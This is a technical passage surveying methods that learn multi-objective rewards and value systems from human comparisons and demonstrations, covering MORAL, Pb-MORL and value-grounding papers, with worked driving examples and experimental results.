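The main argument for demonstrations is that they fix what each component means. Each component depends on one person's behaviour, and the comparisons cannot change it, so the matrix ambiguity does not arise. However, a component represents everything that affects the demonstrator's behaviour, which may be more than one objective. If a fast driver and a careful driver both stop at red lights, both components reward stopping, and no choice of weights can separate out the reward for stopping.

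### Updating the weights

MORAL keeps a probability distribution over the weights. After n answers q₁ to qₙ, Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution

p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) × p(q₁ | w) × … × p(qₙ | w)

where p(w) is the prior distribution and p(q | w) is the Bradley-Terry probability of an answer. For a small example, suppose that the components learned from the fast and the careful driver give the returns used earlier, (4, 1) for overtaking (A) and (1, 3) for staying behind (B). The speed weight has five possible values, all equally likely at first, and the weights sum to one. The passenger then chooses B.

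| Speed weight | Prior probability | Chance of choosing B | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 82% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 62% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 8% | 4% |

The posterior probability is the prior times the chance of the answer, rescaled to sum to one. The mean weight on speed falls from 0.5 to 0.31. If she chooses A when asked the same question again, the mean rises to 0.44, so a single contradictory answer undoes much of the first answer's effect without ruling out any weight.

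MORAL's actual prior is uniform over all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one. These weights need not sum to one, so their total acts as the choice precision. With two components, the total cannot exceed √2, so the method will underestimate the precision of a very reliable chooser. The agent trains on the posterior mean weights until the next question. The larger of the two main experiments used 25 questions over 8 million training steps, or one every 320,000 steps.

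### Choosing the next pair

Peschl and colleagues pick the pair of trajectories (i, j) that maximises

min( E[1 − p(i over j | w)], E[1 − p(j over i | w)] )

where E is the average over the current distribution of weights. Each average measures how much of the distribution one of the two answers would remove, and taking the minimum guards against the less helpful answer. Researchers call this rule volume removal.

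Under the Bradley-Terry model the two averages sum to one, so the highest possible score is 0.5, which a pair gets when its answer is completely unpredictable. An answer can be unpredictable because different plausible weights predict different answers or because the options are nearly equal under all of them, and the question is informative only in the first case. The table uses the prior from the example above, and D is the compromise trajectory with returns of (2, 2).

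| Pair | Score under the rule | Expected information about w |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.42 | 0.25 bits |
| D and B | 0.50 | 0.05 bits |
| A and an identical copy of A | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The rule ranks the most informative pair last. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) maximises expected information instead, citing earlier work that identified failures of volume removal and got consistently better results by maximising information. The flaw may matter less in practice for MORAL. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), the thesis behind MORAL, samples weights with a simplified likelihood, min(1, exp(wᵀΔ)), where Δ is again the chosen return minus the rejected one. An identical pair would score zero if the query rule also used this likelihood, but the published rule uses the Bradley-Terry model.

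Questions chosen to be informative can also be absurd. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows a pair of trajectories that an information-maximising search produced for a simulated car. In one, the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other, it leaves the road and drives backwards. Katz and colleagues instead compute the best trajectory for each of two plausible weight vectors and ask people to compare those.

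MORAL samples pairs from the agent's own recent driving and keeps the pair with the highest score. This takes little compute, but an agent that has settled into one way of driving produces few informative pairs. Peschl and colleagues suggest adding a separate exploration policy to find more informative ones.

### Rescues and deliveries

In the first experiment, called Emergency, an agent has 75 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The engineered objective gives 0.1 points for each step at the extinguisher. The second objective comes from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to rescue people. A script chooses the trajectory with more rescues and breaks ties by time at the extinguisher.

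After 25 questions, the agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. With only ten questions, it consistently rescued everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher. A method that learns a single-number reward from comparisons alone used 1,000 questions and twice as much training, but rescued 5.62 people and spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also had the demonstrations and the engineered reward.

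The second experiment, Delivery, uses a 16 × 16 grid and episodes of 50 steps. The agent can deliver packages, help people or clean tiles, with 12 opportunities for each, and must walk around eight vases to avoid breaking them. Deliveries have an engineered reward. One demonstrator helps people and the other cleans, and both avoid vases. According to Peschl, each demonstrator provided 1,000 demonstrations.

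The scripted chooser has a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and picks whichever trajectory comes closer to it. Peschl and colleagues tried every combination of 1, 2 and 3 for the three tasks, with 25 questions each time. Most of the resulting agents came close to their targets. For a target of 1:2:3, for example, one agent completed about 3 deliveries, 5 help tasks and 7 cleaning tasks. Agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the engineered reward does not account for vases.

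These results show that the agents' behavior matched the chooser's preferences, but not that MORAL recovered correct weights. The chooser's preferences depend only on proportions, so with a 1:1:1 target, one task of each kind ranks equally with five of each. No weighted sum has that property, so there are no true weights to compare with the estimates.

In Delivery, Peschl found that with more than ten questions, active selection gave less than half the deviation from the target ratio that random pairs gave. With very few questions, random pairs did better, perhaps because early answers can move the average weights away from the true ones until later answers balance them. In Emergency, the two methods performed similarly, except that random pairs did worse when Peschl multiplied the engineered reward by ten. *LEMUR* reports only a modest gain from active selection on simulated running robots,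 where segment length mattered more.

### Random and hostile answers

Peschl and colleagues also replaced some of the chooser's answers with coin tosses. In Delivery, with 50 questions, the deviation from the target ratio rose sharply when 10% of answers were random and more slowly after that. With 30% random answers, active selection was still slightly more accurate than randomly selected pairs with perfect answers. Half of all coin tosses match the intended answer, so making 30% of answers random reverses 15% of the labels. In Emergency, with 25 questions, the average deviation over three runs barely changed at any noise level up to 30%, although individual runs varied more.

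A harsher test used only the two learned components and a chooser who always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the chooser could only decide which demonstrator the agent should resemble more, and neither demonstrator broke vases.

Peschl and colleagues support this by proving that, when the weights sum to one and every component comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the best policy minimises a weighted average of its divergences from the demonstrators' trajectory distributions. Peschl adds that the solution is a weighted geometric mean of those distributions, and concludes that trajectories that are sufficiently unlikely for all demonstrators will also be unlikely under the best policy.

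The less the demonstrators' behaviour overlaps, the rarer their shared mistakes must be for the geometric mean to keep them unlikely. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left 98% of the time, another passes it on the right 98% of the time, and each hits it 1.9% of the time. With equal weights, the geometric mean assigns a 23% chance to hitting the obstacle, because each driver almost never passes on the other's usual side.

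### When the demonstrations are poor

The property that protects the agent from a hostile chooser also stops an honest chooser from correcting a bad demonstrator. How much this matters depends on the type of mistake. If a careful driver is sometimes distracted and stays behind the lorry only 70% of the time instead of 90%, the inferred difference in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. The component still assigns a higher reward to staying behind the lorry, and a larger weight can make up for its smaller scale.

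Consistent mistakes are more serious. Suppose the careful driver brakes jerkily because her brake pedal is stiff, and the learned safety component gives a jerky stop one point more than a smooth one. The two stops score equally on speed. Any positive safety weight then gives the jerky stop a higher total score, and a weight of zero makes the totals equal, so no permitted weights can rank the smooth stop higher.

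If a passenger chooses the smooth stop ten times in a row, her choices will still shift the weights. Starting from the five equally likely values above, the mean speed weight rises from 0.5 to 0.81. The algorithm infers from her dislike of jerky braking that she cares little about safety. Demonstrations from a second careful driver with a better pedal would solve the problem, because the comparisons could then move weight to the component learned from that driver.

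The MORAL experiments don't measure this effect, because all the demonstrations came from agents trained on reward functions the researchers had written. Peschl did test the rescue task with 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 demonstrations. Even with ten, the imitation policy rescued nearly everyone. But the discriminator had memorised the small datasets, and the scale of the learned reward varied widely between runs on the same demonstrations, so good imitation is weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

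Such variation matters because small changes in the balance between objectives can change the agent's behavior, so weights tuned for one run can be useless for the next. With hand-set weights in the same task, an extinguisher weight of about 0.2 worked well. At 0.15 the agent spent much less time at the extinguisher, and at 0.25 it no longer rescued everyone.

The components are also fixed before the final policy starts training, and that policy may reach situations the demonstrators never reached. Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they trained a new policy on the finished components. *LEMUR* reports a decline in a rerun of MORAL and attributes it to fixed components.

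People have trouble steering robots, and Biyik and colleagues note that people's preferences about a robot's behaviour also tend to differ from what they demonstrate. MORAL needs few questions, but it seems less efficient when two demonstrators must each supply 1,000 trajectories first. Demonstrations are most useful for behaviour that people produce routinely and well, and for rare events that comparisons may miss. In Delivery, the comparison-only method failed to learn to avoid vases for two of three target ratios, even though the chooser took vases into account. Peschl and colleagues suspect that trajectories with few broken vases rarely appeared in the method's questions.

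### Using comparisons to correct the demonstrations

Comparisons can provide information that even a perfect demonstration lacks. If a passenger demonstrates B as her ideal, we learn that she prefers B to A and D, so her speed weight is below 0.4. We do not learn whether she prefers A or D, but asking her tells us whether the weight is above or below a third. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that comparisons between all trajectories restrict the weights strictly more than optimal demonstrations do. The proof assumes that the objectives are already known.

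As shown earlier, no weighted sum makes D the best choice, so a method that assumes demonstrations are optimal cannot fit weights to a passenger who demonstrates D. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best option and looks for all rewards compatible with that limit. If D is at most 0.3 points below the best option, the speed weight must lie between 0.35 and 0.43. Each comparison adds another constraint. If the passenger also prefers B to A, the range narrows to between 0.35 and 0.40.

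Another approach, T-REX, learns a reward from approximately ranked demonstrations and can extrapolate beyond the best of them. D-REX, a related method, needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise, and ranks the results on the assumption that noisier behaviour is worse. In the braking example, ranking smoother stops above jerkier ones would correct the reward component itself, which MORAL's comparisons cannot do. D-REX would not help there, because it would rank the driver's usual jerky stop above any noisier version.

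*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) creates comparisons from real robot data by pairing a successful attempt at a task with a failed one, so nobody has to judge each pair. However, many of the tasks had too few attempts or far more failures than successes.

Comparisons can also add a missing component. Katz and colleagues started with four hand-written driving objectives and used each person's answers to train a neural network as a fifth, while adjusting all the weights. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each, using 70 answers for training and 30 to select the best networks. On 75 further questions, the fifth component improved predictions by between 2% and 21% for every driver except the one whose choices the original four objectives already predicted best. Adding more than one component brought no significant improvement. The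 new component can duplicate part of the existing ones, which reintroduces some ambiguity. For one driver, it responded strongly to the car's heading, which was already one of the four objectives.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons more selectively. It first identifies which features the demonstrations failed to specify, then asks about those. For the stiff pedal, it would ask about braking if it had identified braking as uncertain. It might not do so if the driver brakes jerkily every time, because the demonstrations could then appear to specify braking very clearly.

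Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer a reward from a demonstrator who performs badly at first and improves over time. They prove guarantees for some models of how the demonstrator learns, and show that no such guarantee is possible for others.

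## Asking for choices under stated trade-offs

MORAL uses comparisons to learn the weights. In Pb-MORL (preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning), Mu and colleagues instead state the weights in each question and use comparisons to learn the objectives. The chooser picks the segment she would prefer if those weights were her own.

### The likelihood and the training loop

A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs d numbers, the learned reward vector. If Ĝ is the discounted sum of these vectors along a segment, the model's chance of an answer under stated weights w is

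P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀ[Ĝ(A) − Ĝ(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a precision of 1, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. The weights are now part of the data. They multiply the network's output but are not an input to it. If they were, the network could learn a separate reward for every weight vector, and answers under one set of weights would not constrain the reward under another.

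The reward network and the agent train together. The agent acts in the environment and stores each step in a replay buffer with the reward vector that the network currently predicts. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws 300 pairs of segments and 10 weight vectors, and collects 3,000 answers, one for each pair under each weight vector. It updates the network and then replaces every stored reward with the new prediction, so that the agent doesn't learn from outdated rewards. *PEBBLE* (2021) had already used this relabelling for single-number rewards.

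The agent learns by envelope Q-learning, an algorithm that Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, designed for known reward vectors. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action. The envelope version estimates a vector Q(s, a, w), the future total on each objective for an agent that acts well under weights w. After a step from state s to state s′, it moves the estimate towards

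r̂(s, a) + γQ(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise wᵀQ(s′, a*, w*)

Here r̂ is the learned reward vector and γ is the discount factor. The search covers all actions and all weight vectors. Suppose the agent has so far found only overtaking (A) for weights (0.3, 0.7), but has found staying behind (B) while training with (0.1, 0.9). B has the higher utility under (0.3, 0.7), so the update adopts it immediately. An algorithm that searched only over actions would have to rediscover B for (0.3, 0.7).

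Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the best achievable utility for every weight vector. The algorithm trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a battery operator can raise the weight on cost when electricity is expensive, without retraining. Because the algorithm maximises a weighted sum, its objective does not favour the compromise policy D. The algorithm also needs a finite list of actions, so *LEMUR* had to replace it to run Pb-MORL on simulated robots with continuous controls.

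### What stated weights identify

Let Δ be the true difference in vector return between two segments. For a Bradley-Terry chooser with precision β, the log-odds of choosing the first segment under weights w are βwᵀΔ. One weight vector therefore gives one equation for d unknowns. Under d linearly independent weight vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix W, the log-odds form a vector L with

L = βWΔ, and so Δ = W⁻¹L/β.

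Suppose a passenger with a precision of 1 picks A over B 62% of the time under (0.5, 0.5) and 38% of the time under (0.3, 0.7). The log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, and the only solution is Δ = (3, −2), the true difference. These answers rule out the reward vector with speed doubled, which fitted one passenger's choices perfectly, because it predicts 60% for the second question instead of 38%.

Applying this to every pair determines each component up to an additive constant. If β is unknown, the components also share an undetermined scale, but their scales relative to one another are still determined. A matrix M cannot mix the components without changing the choice probabilities, because wᵀMΔ would have to equal wᵀΔ for d independent weight vectors, which forces MΔ = Δ for every pair.

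The weight vectors must be linearly independent, but if they are close together, inverting W still magnifies the sampling error. The table assumes 100 answers under each of two weight vectors.

| Stated weights on speed | Standard error of the speed difference (true value 3) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.45 | 3.0 |

Mu and colleagues assume that the weights are spread evenly over the whole range. *LEMUR* instead draws each question's weights from near the teacher's own, and acknowledges that this identifies the components only in that neighbourhood.

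The derivation works only for a chooser who sometimes errs, because perfect choices reveal only the order of the options. Varying the weights partly makes up for this. If a perfect chooser switches from B to A at a speed weight of 0.4, A's advantage in speed must be 1.5 times its disadvantage in safety. She switches between A and D at a speed weight of 1/3, and between D and B at 1/2. The three switching points determine all three differences up to one common factor. But if one segment is better on both objectives, she gives the same answer under all weights, and her answers don't reveal the size of the gap.

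### When the chooser misreads the weights

Suppose now that the chooser reads the weights w but answers as if they were Bw, for some fixed matrix B. Her choices depend on

(Bw)ᵀR = wᵀ(BᵀR)

The algorithm records w, so the reward vector that explains her answers perfectly is BᵀR. The fit is as good as it would be for an accurate chooser.

One natural way to misread the stated weights is to mix in one's own preferences. For example, a passenger whose own weights are (0.5, 0.5) might answer each question using the average of the stated weights and her own. If the stated weights are (0.3, 0.7), she uses (0.4, 0.6), and if they are (0, 1), she uses (0.25, 0.75). B then has 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere.

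| Trajectory | True return (speed, safety) | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| A, overtake | (4, 1) | (3.25, 1.75) |
| B, stay behind | (1, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| D, compromise | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The learned speed component mixes speed and safety in a ratio of three to one, and the speed weight at which the choice switches between A and B moves from 0.4 to 0.3. If a second passenger accurately enters his speed weight as 0.35, the car chooses A and overtakes, even though B is worth 2.3 and A only 2.05 under his own weights.

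The first passenger might never notice, because the two errors cancel if she misreads the weights in the same way when she sets them for her own ride. When she wants the behaviour for a weight of 0.35, she enters 0.2 and gets it. The errors still harm other people, and they harm anyone who wants an extreme trade-off, because no permitted setting produces a true speed weight above 0.75.

More generally, if a chooser gives her own weights w₀ a share λ in every answer and the stated weights the remaining 1 − λ, each learned component equals 1 − λ times the true component plus λw₀ᵀR. At λ = 1 she ignores the stated weights, and every learned component equals her own utility, w₀ᵀR.

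Differences in units have a milder effect. If she counts each point of speed double, B is diagonal and the learned speed component is twice the true one, with no safety mixed in. But a weight of 0.3 then means something different to her than to the next passenger. Objectives that nobody can write down have no agreed units, so this misreading seems hard to avoid.

A few control questions could expose leakage. One could compare two segments known to be equally safe but three points apart in speed. Under weights of (0, 1), an accurate chooser picks each segment half the time, while the passenger above, at a precision of 1, picks the faster one 68% of the time.

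Random slips also distort the trade-off, though less directly. If 15% of a passenger's answers under (1, 0) and (0, 1) flip by accident, the formula above gives a difference of (1.49, −1.19) instead of (3, −2). Flips shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones, so the switching point moves from 0.4 to 0.44.

### What the theorems cover

Mu and colleagues prove four theorems about an idealised chooser who can compare any two segments of any finite length under any weights. Her preferences are symmetric (if she prefers A to B, she does not prefer B to A), consistent (her answer does not depend on when a segment occurs) and transitive. Her answers are based on a bounded true reward, and she never errs, unlike the Bradley-Terry chooser assumed in the likelihood.

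Another assumption is that a policy that is best under some weights stays best under all sufficiently similar weights. Taken literally, this rules out trade-offs. For example, A and B are both best at a speed weight of 0.4, but A stops being best just below 0.4 and B stops being best just above it. The proofs need only a grid of weights fine enough to include a point from every region where one policy is best.

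The first theorem states that a policy that wins every comparison under some weights is on the Pareto front if the segments are long enough. This can fail when a weight is zero, because a policy can then tie for best while being worse on the ignored objective. A corollary shows that 528 steps is long enough when the discount factor is 0.99, rewards are at most one per step, and returns always differ by at least one point. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps.

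According to the second theorem, going through all the weights recovers the whole front if the front is convex. In the driving example, doing this recovers A and B but not D.

The third theorem covers fronts of any shape, so it applies to D as well. It needs only d weight vectors, each putting all the weight on a different objective. The chooser compares every pair of policies on each objective separately, and the algorithm discards any policy that loses to another on all of them. It keeps D because D beats A on safety and B on speed. With 64 possible outcomes and six objectives, this takes 12,096 comparisons, and the total grows with the square of the number of outcomes. Mu and colleagues don't use this procedure in the algorithm they run.

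According to the fourth theorem, which is meant to justify training on the learned reward, maximising that reward gives the best policy for any weights if it ranks all segments as the chooser does. The proof goes from rankings of individual segments to rankings of average returns, which is not valid when outcomes are random. For example, in a task that gives its reward only at the end, a clean overtake might earn (4, 4), a failed one (0, 0), and staying behind (1.5, 1.5). If half of all attempts succeed, overtaking averages (2, 2) and is the better policy. A learned reward that lowers the value of a clean overtake to (2, 2) still ranks the three outcomes correctly under all weights, but overtaking then averages (1, 1), so the agent stays behind. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about error-free comparisons in general.

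### Experiments with an error-free chooser

The scripted chooser in these experiments always picks the segment with the higher discounted return under the stated weights. The baseline is envelope Q-learning trained on the true reward. Mu and colleagues ran five seeds per task and plotted the results as learning curves.

| Task | Objectives | Steps per segment | Pb-MORL compared with training on the true reward |
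|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure: a submarine looks for treasure | Treasure value, time | 7 | Similar expected utility |
| Fruit Tree: a path through a binary tree | Six nutrients | 6 | Equal expected utility, higher hypervolume |
| Resource Gathering: collecting gold and a gem near enemies | Survival, gold, gem | 10 | Near-optimal expected utility, weaker hypervolume |
| Energy storage | Electricity cost, battery life | 10 | Higher expected utility, equal hypervolume |
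| Three-lane highway | Speed, right-hand lane, no collisions | 3 and 6 | Higher on both |

Resource Gathering gives almost no reward until the end of an episode, and Mu and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was imprecise in rare situations. But learning six objectives in Fruit Tree from yes-or-no answers is a considerable achievement and is consistent with the identification argument, although the scores do not directly measure how accurate each component was.

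Mu and colleagues do not give the total number of answers, but it is very large. Their settings specify 3,000 answers every 500 iterations. If an iteration is one step in the environment, a benchmark run of a million steps takes six million answers and a highway run of 200,000 steps takes 1.2 million. Many of these answers are repetitive and easy for a script to produce. With two objectives, asking about one pair under ten random weight vectors mostly locates the weight at which the preference switches, to within about a tenth.

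### Can a learned reward beat the true one?

Mu and colleagues conclude that preferences guided the agent better than the true reward did in the energy and highway tasks. They attribute the energy result to randomness and complex dynamics, which make costs and battery wear hard to optimise directly. In the highway task, the baseline improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. They suggest that it focused too narrowly on speed and had to relearn after collisions, whereas comparisons emphasise the relative merits of safe and aggressive overtaking.

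The scripted chooser computes its answers from the true reward, so the answers contain no information about the task that the reward lacks. Expected utility is also computed from the true reward, so no policy can score higher than one that maximises it. If training on the answers produces a better policy than training on the reward, it must be because the answers make training easier.

This could happen in several ways. An answer about a whole segment can train the network to lower the reward for tailgating, which often precedes a crash, so the agent gets an earlier signal than it would from a penalty on impact. This would help on the highway but is less likely to matter for electricity costs, which the true reward already penalises at every step. The scale of the reward may also matter. When answers contain no errors, the loss keeps falling as the learned differences grow, so their size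 depends partly on how long training lasts, and deep Q-learning can be sensitive to the size of rewards. Mu and colleagues also describe a replay buffer that favours recent experience for their own method, but do not say whether the baseline used it.

Training the baseline for longer, with the same buffer and rescaled rewards, would help to separate these explanations. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) reports a later ten-seed rerun on two other tasks, with the baseline trained to convergence. Pb-MORL reached 87% and 99% of the baseline's hypervolume.

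### Answering under weights that are not one's own

Mu and colleagues did not test with noisy answers or real people. *LEMUR* reports that a version of Pb-MORL adapted to two teachers performed worse when up to 15% of the labels were flipped.

It is still unknown whether people can answer such questions accurately. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that people often cannot specify even their own trade-offs accurately in advance. Adopting someone else's trade-offs seems at least as hard, especially ten times in a row for the same two clips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is far simpler to ask people only about their own trade-offs and about each value separately.

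*LEMUR* reports the closest test with people, a small one in which two of the paper's authors judged videos of a simulated running robot. One followed a written instruction to prefer fast movement, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each gave 200 answers in under half an hour, and the trained robots moved in visibly different ways. People can evidently judge by an assigned goal, at least when they know the method. But "prefer fast movement" is much easier to apply than a speed weight of 0.35. Even at this pace, one round of Pb-MORL's questions could take up to seven and a half hours.

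Mu and colleagues also present the method as a way to handle disagreement between people, such as when some prefer aggressive driving and others prefer cautious driving. But the likelihood requires a weight vector for every answer, and people who disagree do not supply one. An engineer would have to estimate each person's weights first, or ask everyone to ignore their own preferences.

Weights are easiest to imagine when they put everything on one objective. With (1, 0), for example, the chooser just picks the faster segment. The d weight vectors of this kind are linearly independent, so they are enough to identify the whole reward vector for a Bradley-Terry chooser. They also gave the smallest error in the table above. Mixed weights are needed as well only if the chooser never errs.

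## Learning human values from one comparison per value

Two 2026 papers use questions about one objective at a time to learn human values such as comfort, sustainability or professionalism. Each component of the reward vector measures how well an action serves one named value. The vector is called a value grounding because it gives the names a concrete meaning in one setting. A person's value system is their ranking of trajectories considering all the values together. Both papers represent this ranking with trade-off weights, which cannot express an absolute duty, such as never overtaking on a bend, or a wish to work against one of the values.

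### Graded labels for each value

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method with two separate stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time. They also state how much better one trajectory is, as a number y between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Gᵥ(A) − Gᵥ(B)]))

Here Gᵥ is the true return on value v. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a precision of 1, used only to put the difference in returns on a scale from 0 to 1, so the labels involve no randomness. In the driving example, overtaking (A) scores three points higher than staying behind the lorry (B) on speed and two points lower on safety, so the labels are 0.95 for speed and 0.12 for safety.

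For each value, a neural network computes a prediction pᵥ of the label from its own learned returns. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, with the graded label y in place of a yes-or-no answer. The loss is lowest when pᵥ equals y for every pair, which makes the learned difference in return between the two trajectories equal to the true difference. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned returns on each value are then correct up to an added constant. When the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, exact labels on p + 1 well-chosen trajectories determine it completely.

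People would struggle to give exact labels because they would have to tell 0.95 from 0.98 to distinguish a three-point difference from a four-point one. The researchers suggest that people could instead rate each trajectory on a fixed scale, and a program would compute y from the ratings. But a scale from 1 to 5 cannot express a difference of more than four points, and one point may mean more for safety than for speed.

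### When two reward vectors are equivalent

The paper calls two value groundings equivalent if they rank every pair of trajectories the same way under every set of weights. Multiplying all components by the same positive number preserves equivalence, and so does adding a constant to every trajectory's return on one value. Doubling only the speed component does not, because it moves A ahead of B at weights (0.3, 0.7), as shown earlier.

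With enough varied pairs, yes-or-no labels for each value would also prevent the components from mixing, but labels from an expert who never errs would not reveal the components' relative sizes. Labels from a Bradley-Terry expert do reveal them, but only scaled by her precision on each value. If she is twice as precise about speed as about safety, the learned speed component is twice as large as it should be relative to the safety component. Weights learned afterwards can compensate, so predictions stay correct, but the weights then understate how much people care about speed.

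### Weights from behaviour

The second stage learns one agent's weights from the trajectories it chooses. MORAL does the reverse, learning components from demonstrations and weights from comparisons. The argument for this approach, as given earlier, is that demonstrations provide little information about inferior options.

The algorithm holds the components fixed and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It computes a policy for its current weights, compares that policy with the agent's behaviour, and adjusts each weight:

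wᵥ ← wᵥ + η [Gᵥ(agent) − Gᵥ(policy)]

Here Gᵥ is the average return on value v, and η is a small step size. If the agent drives more safely than the computed policy, the weight on safety rises.

### Firefighters and Shanghai's roads

The first simulation has two values, professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving lives at almost any cost). Evacuating residents earns the full point for proximity but earns less for professionalism as the fire gets fiercer. Containing the fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity.

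The second simulation uses a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai. The values are sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time).

The first stage used 10,000 pairs of trajectories for the firefighter task and 7,000 for the road task. The researchers then tested the learned components on new pairs under several sets of weights. The firefighter components ranked about 99% of pairs correctly, and the road components ranked all of them correctly. The road task was easy because the networks received fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs and only had to match each value to the right one. With three features, four well-chosen routes would have been enough.

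In the second stage, every recovered firefighter weight was within 0.002 of the true one. The road weights were less accurate.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | New pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
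| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

Despite these errors, the recovered weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties.

### Why correlated values hide the weights

The researchers attribute the errors to a correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Residential streets, for example, score badly on both. If the options in every comparison differed by the same amount on both values, only the sum of the two weights would affect the choice, and no amount of data could separate the weights. With a weaker correlation, the weights can still be learned, but it takes more comparisons. If the differences on two values have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated weights grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.9 calls for about five times as many comparisons.

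Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. Across the six types of road in the simulation, fuel and time costs per unit of length have a correlation of only about 0.3, although longer routes use more of both. The agents also always took their best route, and the same route can be best over a wide range of weights. Once the computed policy matches all of an agent's routes, further demonstrations add nothing. Comparisons could still help, because the first agent in the table would disagree with its recovered weights on 5% of random pairs, and its answers on those pairs would rule the weights out.

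The simulated firefighters acted with exactly the kind of randomness the algorithm assumes, so how often they took each action showed how large the differences in reward were. This may partly explain why the firefighter weights were so accurate.

It is also the closest the paper comes to testing less rational agents. The value labels were exact, and the algorithm received the agents' true policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with perfect data, but not how quickly faulty labels would degrade its performance.

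Wrong weights do no harm while the agent stays on the same roads. But suppose it moves to a city of electric cars, where the fastest roads use the most energy. If the agent never cared about sustainability but has a recovered weight of 0.15 on it, it might take slower roads than it wants.

### One reward vector for a whole society

In the second paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues study a society whose members agree on what the values mean but weigh them differently. For each pair of trajectories, a person says which one serves each value better and which one she prefers overall, with ties allowed. With d values, this gives d + 1 answers per pair. The method doesn't need graded labels or demonstrations.

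Everyone shares one reward vector, and people with similar preferences form a cluster with its own weights. Training starts from a fixed collection of answers and alternates between two steps. The first assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict her overall choices. The second adjusts the weights and the reward vector to reduce

loss = error on overall choices − difference between clusters + Σ λᵥ × error on the labels for value v

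The multiplier λᵥ can rise when component v fits its labels worse than it did earlier, so the labels for each value take priority over the overall choices. Occasional random changes to the clusters help the algorithm escape poor solutions.

The agent then starts to act and learn with a single policy that takes the weights as input, as in Pb-MORL, so entering each cluster's weights gives one policy per cluster. People continue to answer questions about the agent's recent trajectories, and the algorithm updates the clusters, weights and reward vector as the answers arrive.

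A good reason to learn the components and the weights together is that a reward vector can rank everything correctly on each value even when no weights can reproduce a person's overall ranking. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version for one-off decisions, gives an example.

The same thing can happen in the driving example, where the compromise trajectory D has a return of (2, 2). A passenger with weights of (0.45, 0.55) ranks A first, B second and D last. Suppose the learned vector gives D a return of (3, 2.5) instead. The order is still A, D, B on speed and B, D, A on safety, so all the value labels fit. But any weights that put A ahead of B now also put D ahead of B, so no weights reproduce her ranking. Her overall choices can correct the size of the components only if the algorithm can still change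 them.

### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

The papers use three measures, which four passengers comparing A, B and D in pairs can illustrate.

Coherence is the share of each person's labels for a value that the shared component reproduces, averaged over people. Suppose three passengers rank the trajectories B, D, A on safety, as the component does, while the fourth thinks D is safer than B. The component reproduces all three labels from each of the first three passengers and two of the three from the fourth, so the coherence is 0.92.

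Representativeness is the average share of people's overall choices that their cluster's weights reproduce. One cluster has weights of (0.45, 0.55) and ranks the trajectories A, B, D. The other has weights of (0.3, 0.7) and ranks them B, D, A. If three passengers agree exactly with their clusters and the fourth, who belongs to the first cluster, ranks the trajectories A, D, B, representativeness is also 0.92.

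Conciseness is the smallest share of pairs on which any two clusters disagree. The two clusters here disagree on A versus B and A versus D, but both prefer B to D, so conciseness is 0.67. Giving the fourth passenger her own cluster would raise representativeness to 1 and lower conciseness to 0.33.

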